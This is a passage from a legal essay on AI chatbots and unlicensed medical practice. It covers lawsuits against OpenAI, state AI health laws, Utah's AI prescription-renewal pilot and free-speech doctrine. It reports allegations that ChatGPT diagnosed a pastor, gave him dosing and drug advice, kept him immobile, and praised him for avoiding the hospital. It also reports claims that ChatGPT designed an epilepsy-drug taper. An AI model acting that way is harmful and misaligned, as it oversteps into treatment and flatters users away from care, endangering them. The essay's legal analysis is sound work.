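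OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It told Bloomberg Law that the chats took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care". Retiring the old model may weaken the case for a court order against current products, but it does not affect whether OpenAI is liable for a death in 2025.

### Scott Winters and the recovery plan

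Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), dated July 21, gives the fullest account of a chatbot moving from providing information to giving advice. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had a digestive disorder called small intestinal bacterial overgrowth and a chronic inflammation of the prostate. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024, and his early medical questions were general, such as how the two conditions were connected and whether it was typical to have both in one's mid-fifties.

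By October he was asking why his own thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a health care provider. In February 2025 he asked whether certain prostate test results were normal for his condition. According to Winters, ChatGPT said they were not typical, asked whether the results were his, and offered to help with a treatment plan tailored to his symptoms. In March it gave him a schedule of supplement doses for morning, midday and evening.

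That June, Winters had a dizzy spell at home and another four days later while preaching. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. It allegedly advised him when to take one prescription drug and approved a combination of two others. It also wrote a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner for weeks, and used his religious faith to reassure him. When he said people at his church thought he should go to the hospital, it praised him for choosing "a calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path to recovery".

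On July 13, 2025, large blood clots in both lungs nearly killed Winters. He alleges that his doctors traced the clots to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he probably never had dysautonomia.

OpenAI could contest the link between its chatbot and the clots. Emergency workers examined Winters after he fell ill in church and told him he appeared stable. His dizziness also made it hard for him to leave the recliner, whatever ChatGPT advised. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused some of the earlier symptoms. This could help either side, because it suggests that he was already ill before most of the advice, but also that a doctor might have found the clots in time.

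The company could also point to replies that did mention doctors. Winters's own account includes the advice about his thigh, a passing reference to a neurologist and a remark that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider". His lawyers, however, use a chart to argue that such reminders became rarer as he relied on ChatGPT more.

OpenAI responded publicly that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Like its other disclaimers, this statement helps OpenAI more under the representation rule than under the conduct rule.

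### How private plaintiffs use a licensing law

A private person cannot prosecute OpenAI under California's ban on unlicensed practice. Winters instead uses the ban to support a claim of negligence per se, a doctrine that treats the violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. Under California's rules, he must show that OpenAI broke the law, that the violation caused his injury, that the law exists to prevent that kind of injury, and that he is one of the people it protects. If he succeeds, the court will presume that OpenAI was careless unless the company proves otherwise.

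The presumption could help Winters because he would otherwise have to prove how a careful AI company behaves, and there is little settled practice to go by. But to get it, he must first prove that OpenAI practiced medicine, and the older cases don't settle whether a defendant who offered only words has done that.

OpenAI could also argue that bad advice, not the lack of a license, injured Winters, and that he should have to prove the company was careless in letting ChatGPT give it. Winters also alleges carelessness, in separate claims for negligent design and failure to warn. Liability law governs whether ChatGPT counts as a product and whether OpenAI is protected by Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for other people's content.

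Winters argues in advance that OpenAI cannot use California's exemption for unlicensed practitioners who disclose their status, because it never disclosed that ChatGPT had no license.

He also accuses OpenAI of violating AB 489, which bars AI products from using terms that imply a licensed person is giving the care. This part of his case looks weaker, because his two examples are ChatGPT's confident, doctor-like tone and its use of his medical history. Unlike Emilie, ChatGPT did not claim to hold a license in either example. OpenAI is also likely to argue that the law did not yet apply, since it took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his clots and seven months after Nelson's death.

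The Unfair Competition Law also lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws. Winters argues that practicing medicine without a license was one such practice. He can ask for restitution and an injunction, but generally only if he lost money or property. That is probably why he argues that he paid for ChatGPT with valuable personal data. If a court accepted this, prosecutors in Texas might use the same argument to meet that state's payment requirement.

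Lawyers had tried a version of this argument in November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 23-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT for his mental illness and death. Their unfair competition claim uses California's ban on unlicensed psychotherapy, and Winters added the same allegation to his. The approach is also spreading beyond health care. An insurer has sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

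In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February 3 order from the Superior Court of California, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 earlier suits against OpenAI, including Shamblin's, in one court. He also paused any challenges to the plaintiffs' legal theories until a single judge took over the group. ArentFox Schiff reported that Winters's suit later joined the group. The order was about efficiency and did not consider whether a chatbot can practice medicine.

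### Mental health treatment and an epilepsy drug

Two more suits concern advice about treatment. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a man who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treating his mental health problems, and that a crisis followed. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, the plaintiff claims product liability, unfair competition and, like Winters, negligence based on California's business code.

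If the mental health case is decided, the ruling could address the question that Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen raise. The court would have to separate treatment advice from ordinary supportive conversation, which is easier when a chatbot recommends a drug than when it suggests a way of thinking about a problem.

The most recent suit involves Bowen Wan, a Chinese citizen with epilepsy who lived in Seattle and died in 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in California in late October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her seizure medicine and so effectively practiced medicine without a license. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. The parents are making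 product liability claims, and no court has yet ruled on whether the taper contributed to her death.

This suit may fit the conduct rule best of all the private suits. A schedule for stopping a prescription drug applies to one patient and one condition, and doctors routinely write such schedules. The schedule also resembles Andrews's advice to Roberta Pressman to stop her medication, except that ChatGPT allegedly supplied the doses too. Because Wan died in 2026, her parents may be able to avoid the timing problem that AB 489 poses for Winters and the Nelson family, at least for any chats that took place after the law came into force.

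### Why none of these suits is about a literature summary

None of these suits accuses a company of practicing medicine by summarizing studies. The Wan case is the closest to the aspirin example, but it matches request 5, a plan for stopping a drug. The Nelson suit involves both request 4, what to take, and request 5, how much and when. The mental health suit appears to concern request 4. In the Pennsylvania case, the investigator described his own symptoms, as in request 3, and then asked about an assessment for medication. But the state's claim depends on the false license, which a chatbot could give while answering any of the five requests.

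Winters made nearly every type of request on the list. His first questions about his two conditions, including one about people in their mid-fifties, roughly his own age, were close to requests 1 and 2. He describes those exchanges as impersonal and does not blame them for his injury. His complaint is about later exchanges, once ChatGPT had his test results, symptoms and a record of his earlier chats.

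The order he wants would make a similar distinction. Among other things, he asks the court to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around this. That would rule out requests 4 and 5 and probably many versions of request 3. Depending on its wording, the order could even affect request 1, since a question about what trials show about aspirin is also a question about treatment.

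## State laws written for AI in health care

Several states have now passed laws that mention AI by name, in addition to their older licensing statutes. Some restrict what an AI product may claim to be, some restrict what it may do, and some require companies or clinics to disclose that they use AI. Utah has been more permissive and has agreed to let a few companies test AI systems that renew or write prescriptions.

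### False titles and licenses

California's AB 489, which Winters and Nelson's parents both cite, deals with false credentials. The state already banned misleading professional titles. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) points to section 2054 of the business code, which stops unlicensed people from using letters or terms that suggest they are physicians. But the older rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations posing as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

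The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets the state enforce existing title bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a banned term in its "advertising or functionality". It also prohibits any term implying that the system's care, advice, reports or assessments come from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". Because the law covers functionality as well as advertising, a company can be responsible for a title that its model makes up during a chat, as Emilie did with its license number.

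The boards that license each profession enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so violations could add up quickly for a service with millions of users. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the Medical Board of California planned an enforcement code for these cases. The act does not expressly let patients sue, which may be another obstacle for Winters and Nelson's parents.

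AB 489 has no exception for disclaimers, so a notice in the terms of service would not excuse a chatbot that claims to be a cardiologist. A notice might still affect whether a term is misleading. For example, Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription trial, also offers an "AI doctor" that discusses symptoms and suggests diagnoses (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*). The "AI" in the name makes it harder to argue that users expect a human, but the older rules restrict the word "doctor" itself, so a board could still object.

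California's AB 489 added a chapter to the state's code called "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence", which doesn't limit the advice itself. An assistant that never implies it has a license can tell a user to stop taking aspirin without breaking AB 489, though it may break the state's older ban on unlicensed practice. According to the essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, Oregon and Tennessee have narrower title rules. Oregon's covers nursing titles and Tennessee's covers mental health titles, so a chatbot posing as a cardiologist wouldn't break either one.

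### Bans on AI therapy

Other states restrict the service itself, mainly in mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November 2026. Counts differ because the laws vary. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counted six states with such laws, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots but does not ban them.

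Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in health care in 2025. Illinois defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health, and lets only licensed professionals provide it. They may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as keeping notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that is open to the public and isn't presented as therapy.

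Nevada's definition is closer to the traditional idea of professional practice. It covers services that a licensed provider would typically offer to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness and emotional or behavioral disorders. A company may not program an AI system to do something that would count as such care if a person did it, or advertise that the system can provide such care. Nevada also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be professional care.

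The word "improve" makes the Illinois definition very broad. When a chatbot suggests a breathing exercise to an anxious user, that is arguably an attempt to improve the user's mental health. An article recommending the same exercise would be exempt as self-help material, but it's less clear whether the exemption covers a private conversation that adapts the article to one user. Nevada's law avoids some of this problem by comparing the chatbot with a human professional, but applying it still requires deciding how much tailored conversation amounts to professional care, which the older cases left open.

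The bans restrict conversation, so they may also face free speech challenges under *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court case about talk therapy.

### Disclosure rules

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, physicians' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. When the California Legislature passed AB 489, it summarized the rule as requiring each message to include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. A provider can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

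This rule depends on who sends the message. If a clinic's software tells a patient that his test results suggest he can stop taking aspirin, the clinic must add the notice or have a clinician check the message. AB 3030 does not apply if the patient gets the same reply directly from ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not a clinic. The legislature was regulating medical practices, where patients would normally assume a person wrote to them, though the distinction seems backwards if the aim is to warn people when no professional has checked the advice.

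Laws on companion chatbots cover some of the conversations that AB 3030 misses. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies several themes that the laws share, including disclosure that the user is talking to AI, protection of minors, plans for users in crisis, and bans on misrepresentations about licensed professional services. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ in which products they cover, and some may not apply to a general-purpose assistant that answers a question about aspirin.

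### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so a company can test a new use of AI. On January 6, 2026, it announced a trial with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the trial the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

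The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic to renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The list includes aspirin and the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, but no controlled substances. The software may not start a new drug or change a patient's treatment.

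A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it refers the case to a physician.
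4. It asks about the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and lab tests, allergies, and current symptoms.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
6. The pharmacy receives the approved renewal with a label showing that it came from AI. The pharmacist can send it to a physician for review.

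Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians check a monthly sample of 5–10%. Under the agreement, these patient counts apply to the whole program, although Hooper, Lundy & Bookman described the first 250 as a limit for each drug class.

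The later phases rely heavily on the software to refer difficult cases. Goodman and Morgan, who research AI safety in medicine, warn that AI is much worse at detecting when it needs help than at passing medical exams. Reviewing a monthly sample would catch some mistakes, but only after patients had received the drugs.

If Doctronic follows these rules, the state's licensing division promises not to pursue it for unlicensed practice, or to pursue the physicians whose names appear on the renewals. The promise covers only renewals, not Doctronic's free chat about symptoms. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

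### The medical board's objection

In a letter on April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

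The aspirin example supports this concern. If a doctor prescribed aspirin and rivaroxaban together years ago, renewing both would continue the combination despite the trial evidence against it, and Doctronic's software is not allowed to stop either drug. Referring the patient to a physician would be safe, but the software would do so only if it treated a long-standing prescription as a possible problem.

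The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the software already had to ask about side effects and interactions. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and invited it to help review the data. Physician approval answers the immediate safety concern better than the long-term one, because the trial is meant to reduce that review.

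The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the board's concern and in June urged it to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the program's five overseers were AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, lists a separate advisory group that includes clinicians.

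### Results and current status

TechTarget reported that, in the early data, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing physicians agreed with the software's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. Yesil, a physician, notes that agreement shows only that the software followed the protocol and doesn't establish that patients avoided harm.

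The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the trial. Where the software and the physicians disagreed, the risk to the patient was at most minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards protected ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

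These results are encouraging, but the trial was small. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80. The state has since removed one drug from the list.

In July, Doctronic was still in the first phase and expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state has granted one.

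Utah has expanded the program. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla Health's AI may write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This goes further than renewal because no clinician has already chosen the drug. Legion Health, a virtual clinic, plans to start renewing some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients before the end of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

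### The five requests under the new laws

The therapy bans do not cover a question about aspirin, so the table applies them to the same five requests about an antidepressant.

| Law | Requests 1 and 2: evidence about a group | Request 3: evidence for "people like me" | Request 4: "Should I stop?" | Request 5: a plan or a changed prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Allowed if the assistant does not imply a license | Same | Same | Same, but the older licensing law still applies |
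| Illinois and Nevada therapy bans | Probably allowed as education | Unclear | Probably banned | Almost certainly banned |
| California AB 3030, for messages from clinics | Probably no notice needed | Clinic adds a notice unless a professional reviews the message | Same as request 3 | Same as request 3 |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covers renewals, but not stopping or changing a drug |

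None of these laws mentions literature summaries. The Illinois and Nevada exemptions for educational and self-help material come closest. AB 489 could apply even to request 1, because it covers "reports" as well as advice. A summary of the aspirin trials would break the law if the assistant presented it as the work of a licensed cardiologist.

Utah's officials seem comfortable with AI that provides information. Their presentation to the medical board lists OpenEvidence and "tailored health information" for patients among the benefits AI already offers when done well. But it also lists unlicensed practice as a policy issue that still needs study, so it doesn't settle how much tailoring is acceptable.

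### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state laws that his administration considers a burden on AI. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, although Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, described this order as blocking the laws it targets. The administration can challenge state laws in court or attach conditions to some federal funding. Overriding them directly would require an act of Congress or a valid federal rule based on one.

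States have since passed more AI laws. In October 2026, New York adopted wider restrictions on how companion chatbots behave with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

The traditional licensing laws are probably the least vulnerable to this campaign, because they apply to everyone and do not single out AI. AB 489 is also fairly secure, since it mostly extends to AI companies a rule that people already have to follow. The therapy bans are easier targets because they name AI and restrict what it can do. A broad enough act of Congress could still override all of these laws, so its exact wording would matter a good deal.

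Utah, by contrast, permits something that federal law may forbid. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Payne there was a "high likelihood" that Utah and Doctronic were not complying with the federal law on medical devices. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, agreed that the state's waiver has no effect on federal law. The waiver would therefore not protect Doctronic if FDA intervened, though the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to.

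## How far free speech protects medical information and advice

A state can punish someone for operating on patients without a medical license, because surgery is an act, but not for writing a surgical textbook without one. The First Amendment protects speech, including much that turns out to be wrong. Telling one person to stop taking aspirin falls between these cases, because the advice consists entirely of words but the person may rely on it as they would on a doctor's advice.

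Judges use three main tests for laws that affect speech. Under rational-basis review, which applies to ordinary rules about conduct, a rule only has to be reasonable. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies when a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The state must then show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law targets speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. A state defending a licensing law therefore wants the judge to treat advice as conduct rather than speech, and the person who gave the advice wants the opposite.

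### Investment newsletters and the personal-judgment test

The test that courts have used most often for advice comes from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about investment newsletters. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's investment advice firm after he was convicted of offenses that included misusing a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the free speech question. It concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalized advice and had exempted genuine publications.

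Justice Byron White, joined by two other justices, thought the statute did cover Lowe, so he had to consider the First Amendment. In his view, the government may require a license of someone who personally takes charge of a client's affairs and purports to exercise judgment for that client, based on the client's own needs. If the speaker has no such connection with a particular person, a license requirement restricts speech and is much harder to justify. White drew on a 1945 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a state may license doctors but may not make it a crime to urge people to follow or reject a school of medical thought.

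White's opinion was not binding, but many lower courts adopted his test. The test easily distinguishes a doctor who prescribes a drug, and so takes a patient's affairs in hand, from someone who writes a textbook. An AI assistant is harder to classify. One that can read a user's medical records may know more about the user than a new doctor would. Whether it "purports" to exercise judgment for the user is less clear if its maker states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, although a reply such as "stop taking the aspirin" would undercut that disclaimer.

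### A diet blogger and a newspaper columnist

Steve Cooksey, a North Carolina man with diabetes, blogged about the low-carbohydrate diet that he believed had freed him from needing medication. He also answered readers' questions in an advice column and offered paid coaching. In 2012 the state's dietetics board sent him a copy of his website marked up in red pen. The board let him describe his own diet but told him he needed a license to answer a diabetic reader's specific question, because it considered that assessment and counseling.

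In *Cooksey v. Futrell* (2013), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Cooksey could sue because the board's warnings had led him to censor himself. The board later relaxed its guidelines, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the First Amendment protected his advice.

John Rosemond, who held a psychology license in North Carolina, wrote a parenting column that ran in newspapers around the country. In 2013, the parents of an underachieving 17-year-old wrote to him, and he advised them to take away the boy's privileges until he improved. Kentucky's psychology board ordered Rosemond to stop, saying he was practicing psychology there without a license. In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), a federal judge in Kentucky applied strict scrutiny and ruled for Rosemond, who had never met the family and had no professional relationship with them.

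Rosemond's column was individualized in form, since he answered real parents who asked what to do about their son. But he wrote it for thousands of readers and based his advice on a single letter. An AI assistant replies to one person in private, can ask for missing facts, and may continue the conversation for months, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Scott Winters. Such exchanges are closer to Cooksey's coaching, which no court ruled on.

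### The end of a separate rule for professionals

Several federal appeals courts had meanwhile built a doctrine of "professional speech," based partly on White's test, that gave what professionals told their clients less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge to a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers to disclose that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court held, five to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

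The Court kept two exceptions, which let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. Later disputes have centered on the second. The part of the ruling on unlicensed centers may also matter to AI companies. California had offered little evidence that patients were confused about the centers' status, and its required notice was burdensome. A state that orders chatbots to disclose that they have no license should therefore be ready to prove that users need the notice, and should keep it short.

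Two appeals courts then reached opposite results in cases about advice. Heather Del Castillo, a health coach in Florida, had a private nutrition certificate but no state license. After an undercover investigator asked her for help losing weight, the state fined her $500 and charged her about $250 in costs. In *Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's dietetics law. It reasoned that assessing a client's nutritional needs and developing a plan to meet them is professional conduct, and that the talking involved is incidental.

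The other case concerned Ronald Hines, a retired and disabled Texas veterinarian who answered pet owners' questions by email. He charged a flat fee but waived it for people who could not pay, and asked for the animal's complete medical records. Texas requires a veterinarian to examine an animal or visit the place where it lives before treating it. Although his website said he was not practicing veterinary medicine, the state fined him $500, put him on probation for a year and made him retake part of the licensing exam.

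The Fifth Circuit ruled against Hines in 2015 under the professional speech doctrine. It reconsidered the same rule after *NIFLA* and ruled for him in *Hines v. Pardue* (2024). One of his emails explained to a bird's owner how to make and fit a new leg splint. The court held that the law regulated his speech directly, because Texas penalized him only for communicating a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The state did not object to his watching the owner's video of the bird, and he had not fitted the splint himself.

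The rule then failed intermediate scrutiny. The state's experts showed that physical examinations are useful, but they could not identify any animal that Hines had harmed in nearly 20 years of answering emails. Hines could also have satisfied the statute by visiting an animal's home without examining it, which made it hard to argue that the rule prevented wrong diagnoses.

*Hines* is the better precedent for an AI company because the advice was individual, written and remote. But a state could probably offer stronger evidence of harm from chatbots than Texas had against Hines. The lawsuits against OpenAI describe deaths and a near-fatal illness, and a court could consider that evidence if the plaintiffs prove their claims.

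### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The Supreme Court returned to the subject on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, wanted to talk with young clients who hoped to change their sexual attractions or become comfortable with their birth sex. A 2019 Colorado law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to conversation, and did not object to banning physical techniques such as electric shocks. The lower courts had ruled for Colorado because they considered her therapy professional conduct.

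In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles had only spoken, and that Colorado could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it treatment. The law also favored one viewpoint, because it let a counselor help a client accept being gay or go through a gender transition, but not help a client who wanted the opposite.

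Gorsuch recognized only two situations in which speech counts as incidental to conduct. In the first, the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as selling contraband. In the second, the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires prevents someone from burning a flag. Neither applied to Chiles. Her clients could lawfully take the steps she wanted to discuss, and the Supreme Court noted Colorado's concession that unlicensed "life coaches" could give the same advice.

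The first of these conditions is a problem for states that want to punish AI advice about medication. Patients may lawfully stop taking aspirin, so advice to stop is not tied to an unlawful act.

Colorado also argued that states have always controlled substandard medical care, even when the care consists of words. The Court rejected each of its three historical examples:

- Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications people need before they practice, and do not automatically allow a state to dictate a professional's opinions.
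- Informed-consent laws regulate speech connected to a physical procedure, which would be an assault without the patient's consent.
- Malpractice law requires a patient to prove an injury, which leaves more room for speech.

The justices called the question before them narrow and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review. Much remained unsettled, as shown by two further opinions that the law professors Barnett and Blackman (2026) reprint in *Chiles v. Salazar*, part of a casebook supplement. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result because of the viewpoint discrimination. She wrote that a law restricting what counselors discuss without taking a side would raise "a different and more difficult question" and might deserve a milder test.

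Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Colorado had banned a harmful treatment and had limited speech only because the treatment uses speech. Chiles could still praise conversion therapy in public, and even to her patients, as long as she did not provide it to minors. Jackson proposed a narrow category of "professional medical speech", meaning what a health professional says to a patient in order to provide care, within their professional relationship and the professional's expertise. She pointed out that all regulation of medical standards favors some views over others. For example, a state could surely require doctors to discourage smoking, or forbid a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less.

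Her examples are the hardest ones for the majority. Gorsuch answered that professional consensus changes. Many medical experts once considered homosexuality a disorder, and under Colorado's reasoning, a state at that time could have punished counselors for telling gay patients that they were not ill.

### What *Chiles* means for licensing laws

Colorado's law restricted what licensed people could say, whereas a licensing statute determines who may practice. It forbids an unlicensed person to give a patient any diagnosis, or to advise the patient either to keep taking aspirin or to stop. Because the statute applies regardless of the viewpoint expressed, it looks more like the kind of law on which Kagan reserved judgment.

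On the narrow reading, *Chiles* leaves the older licensing statutes mostly intact. *With Chiles v. Salazar, the Supreme Court Weighs In on Viewpoint Discrimination*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, emphasizes that the decision covers only talk therapy. But it also says the Court weakened defenses based on the history of licensing and malpractice.

The broad reading relies more on the Court's reasoning about speech than on the facts of the case. If talk therapy is speech, dietary advice and many diagnoses must be speech too, and requiring a license for them restricts who may speak. Some of the ruling's critics also read it broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say. An essay on SCOTUSblog asks whether states can still effectively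 regulate any professional speech, or whether patients will have to rely on malpractice suits after they are hurt.

A trial court has since applied *Chiles* to a license requirement. Elizabeth Brokamp, a counselor licensed in Virginia, wanted to treat clients in Washington, D.C. by video. The District told her she would need its license even if she disclosed that she did not have one. On June 24, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* that the requirement violated the First Amendment as applied to her. Her practice consisted of speaking to clients, and the requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny. The District had not adequately explained why an experienced, licensed counselor needed a second license to protect clients there, according to the National Association of Social Workers' analysis, *Federal Court Applies Chiles v.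 Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge*.

NASW considers the ruling narrow but worries that courts will start treating other professional standards as restrictions on speech. Soon after the decision, WTOP's *Virginia counselor wins a D.C. licensing case based on free speech* (2026) reported that the District might still appeal and that Brokamp was not yet comfortable accepting clients there.

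Brokamp challenged the District's "practice act", its version of the conduct rule, but not its "title act", which stops unlicensed people from calling themselves licensed counselors. The title act is much easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to fraud and none to misleading advertising. Pennsylvania's case over the chatbot that claimed a medical license is therefore less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the bans on AI therapy or a case about advice alone.

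*Brokamp* still helps AI companies less than it may seem to, because Hines, Chiles and Brokamp all held a license from some state, so nobody doubted that they were qualified. Del Castillo had no license and lost her case. After *Chiles*, the Eleventh Circuit's view that her advice was conduct is harder to defend, but Florida could concede that the advice was speech and argue that the law protects clients from unqualified advisers. A state could make the same argument about a chatbot. The company's best reply might be that software cannot obtain a medical license, so requiring one amounts to a complete ban on AI advice, even though warnings or safety testing would restrict less speech.

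### Two theories of professional speech

Before *NIFLA*, Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, defended a separate theory of professional speech. In *Professional Speech* (2016), she described professions as knowledge communities, whose members share methods and standards for deciding what is true. A doctor's advice passes that community's knowledge on to a patient, who usually cannot check it and has to trust the doctor. Haupt argued that the First Amendment should therefore stop a state from making doctors contradict medical knowledge, but should not protect doctors from malpractice claims when their advice falls below the profession's standards. A doctor who speaks in public debate, outside any relationship with a patient, has the same freedom as everyone else.

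Lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represented Cooksey, Rosemond, Del Castillo, Hines and Brokamp, take the opposite view. One of them, Paul Sherman, argued in *Occupational Speech and the First Amendment* (2015) that advice is speech and that courts should protect it as they do other speech. The Supreme Court has moved toward this view, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Exception for Professional-Client Speech* (2026) treats *Chiles* as having settled the point. Jackson's dissent is closer to Haupt's theory.

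Haupt's account better explains why patients can sue doctors for bad advice but generally cannot sue the author of a bad book. Its weakness, as Gorsuch objected, is that it depends on a profession having reliable knowledge to pass on. It also fits AI poorly, because no profession trained a model, admitted it or can expel it, even if the model accurately repeats the medical consensus on aspirin. Under Haupt's theory, the state has good reason to treat a chatbot's personal advice differently from a doctor's. Under Sherman's approach, the outcome would depend only on whether the state can prove that its restriction is necessary, not on who belongs to the profession.

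### Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech

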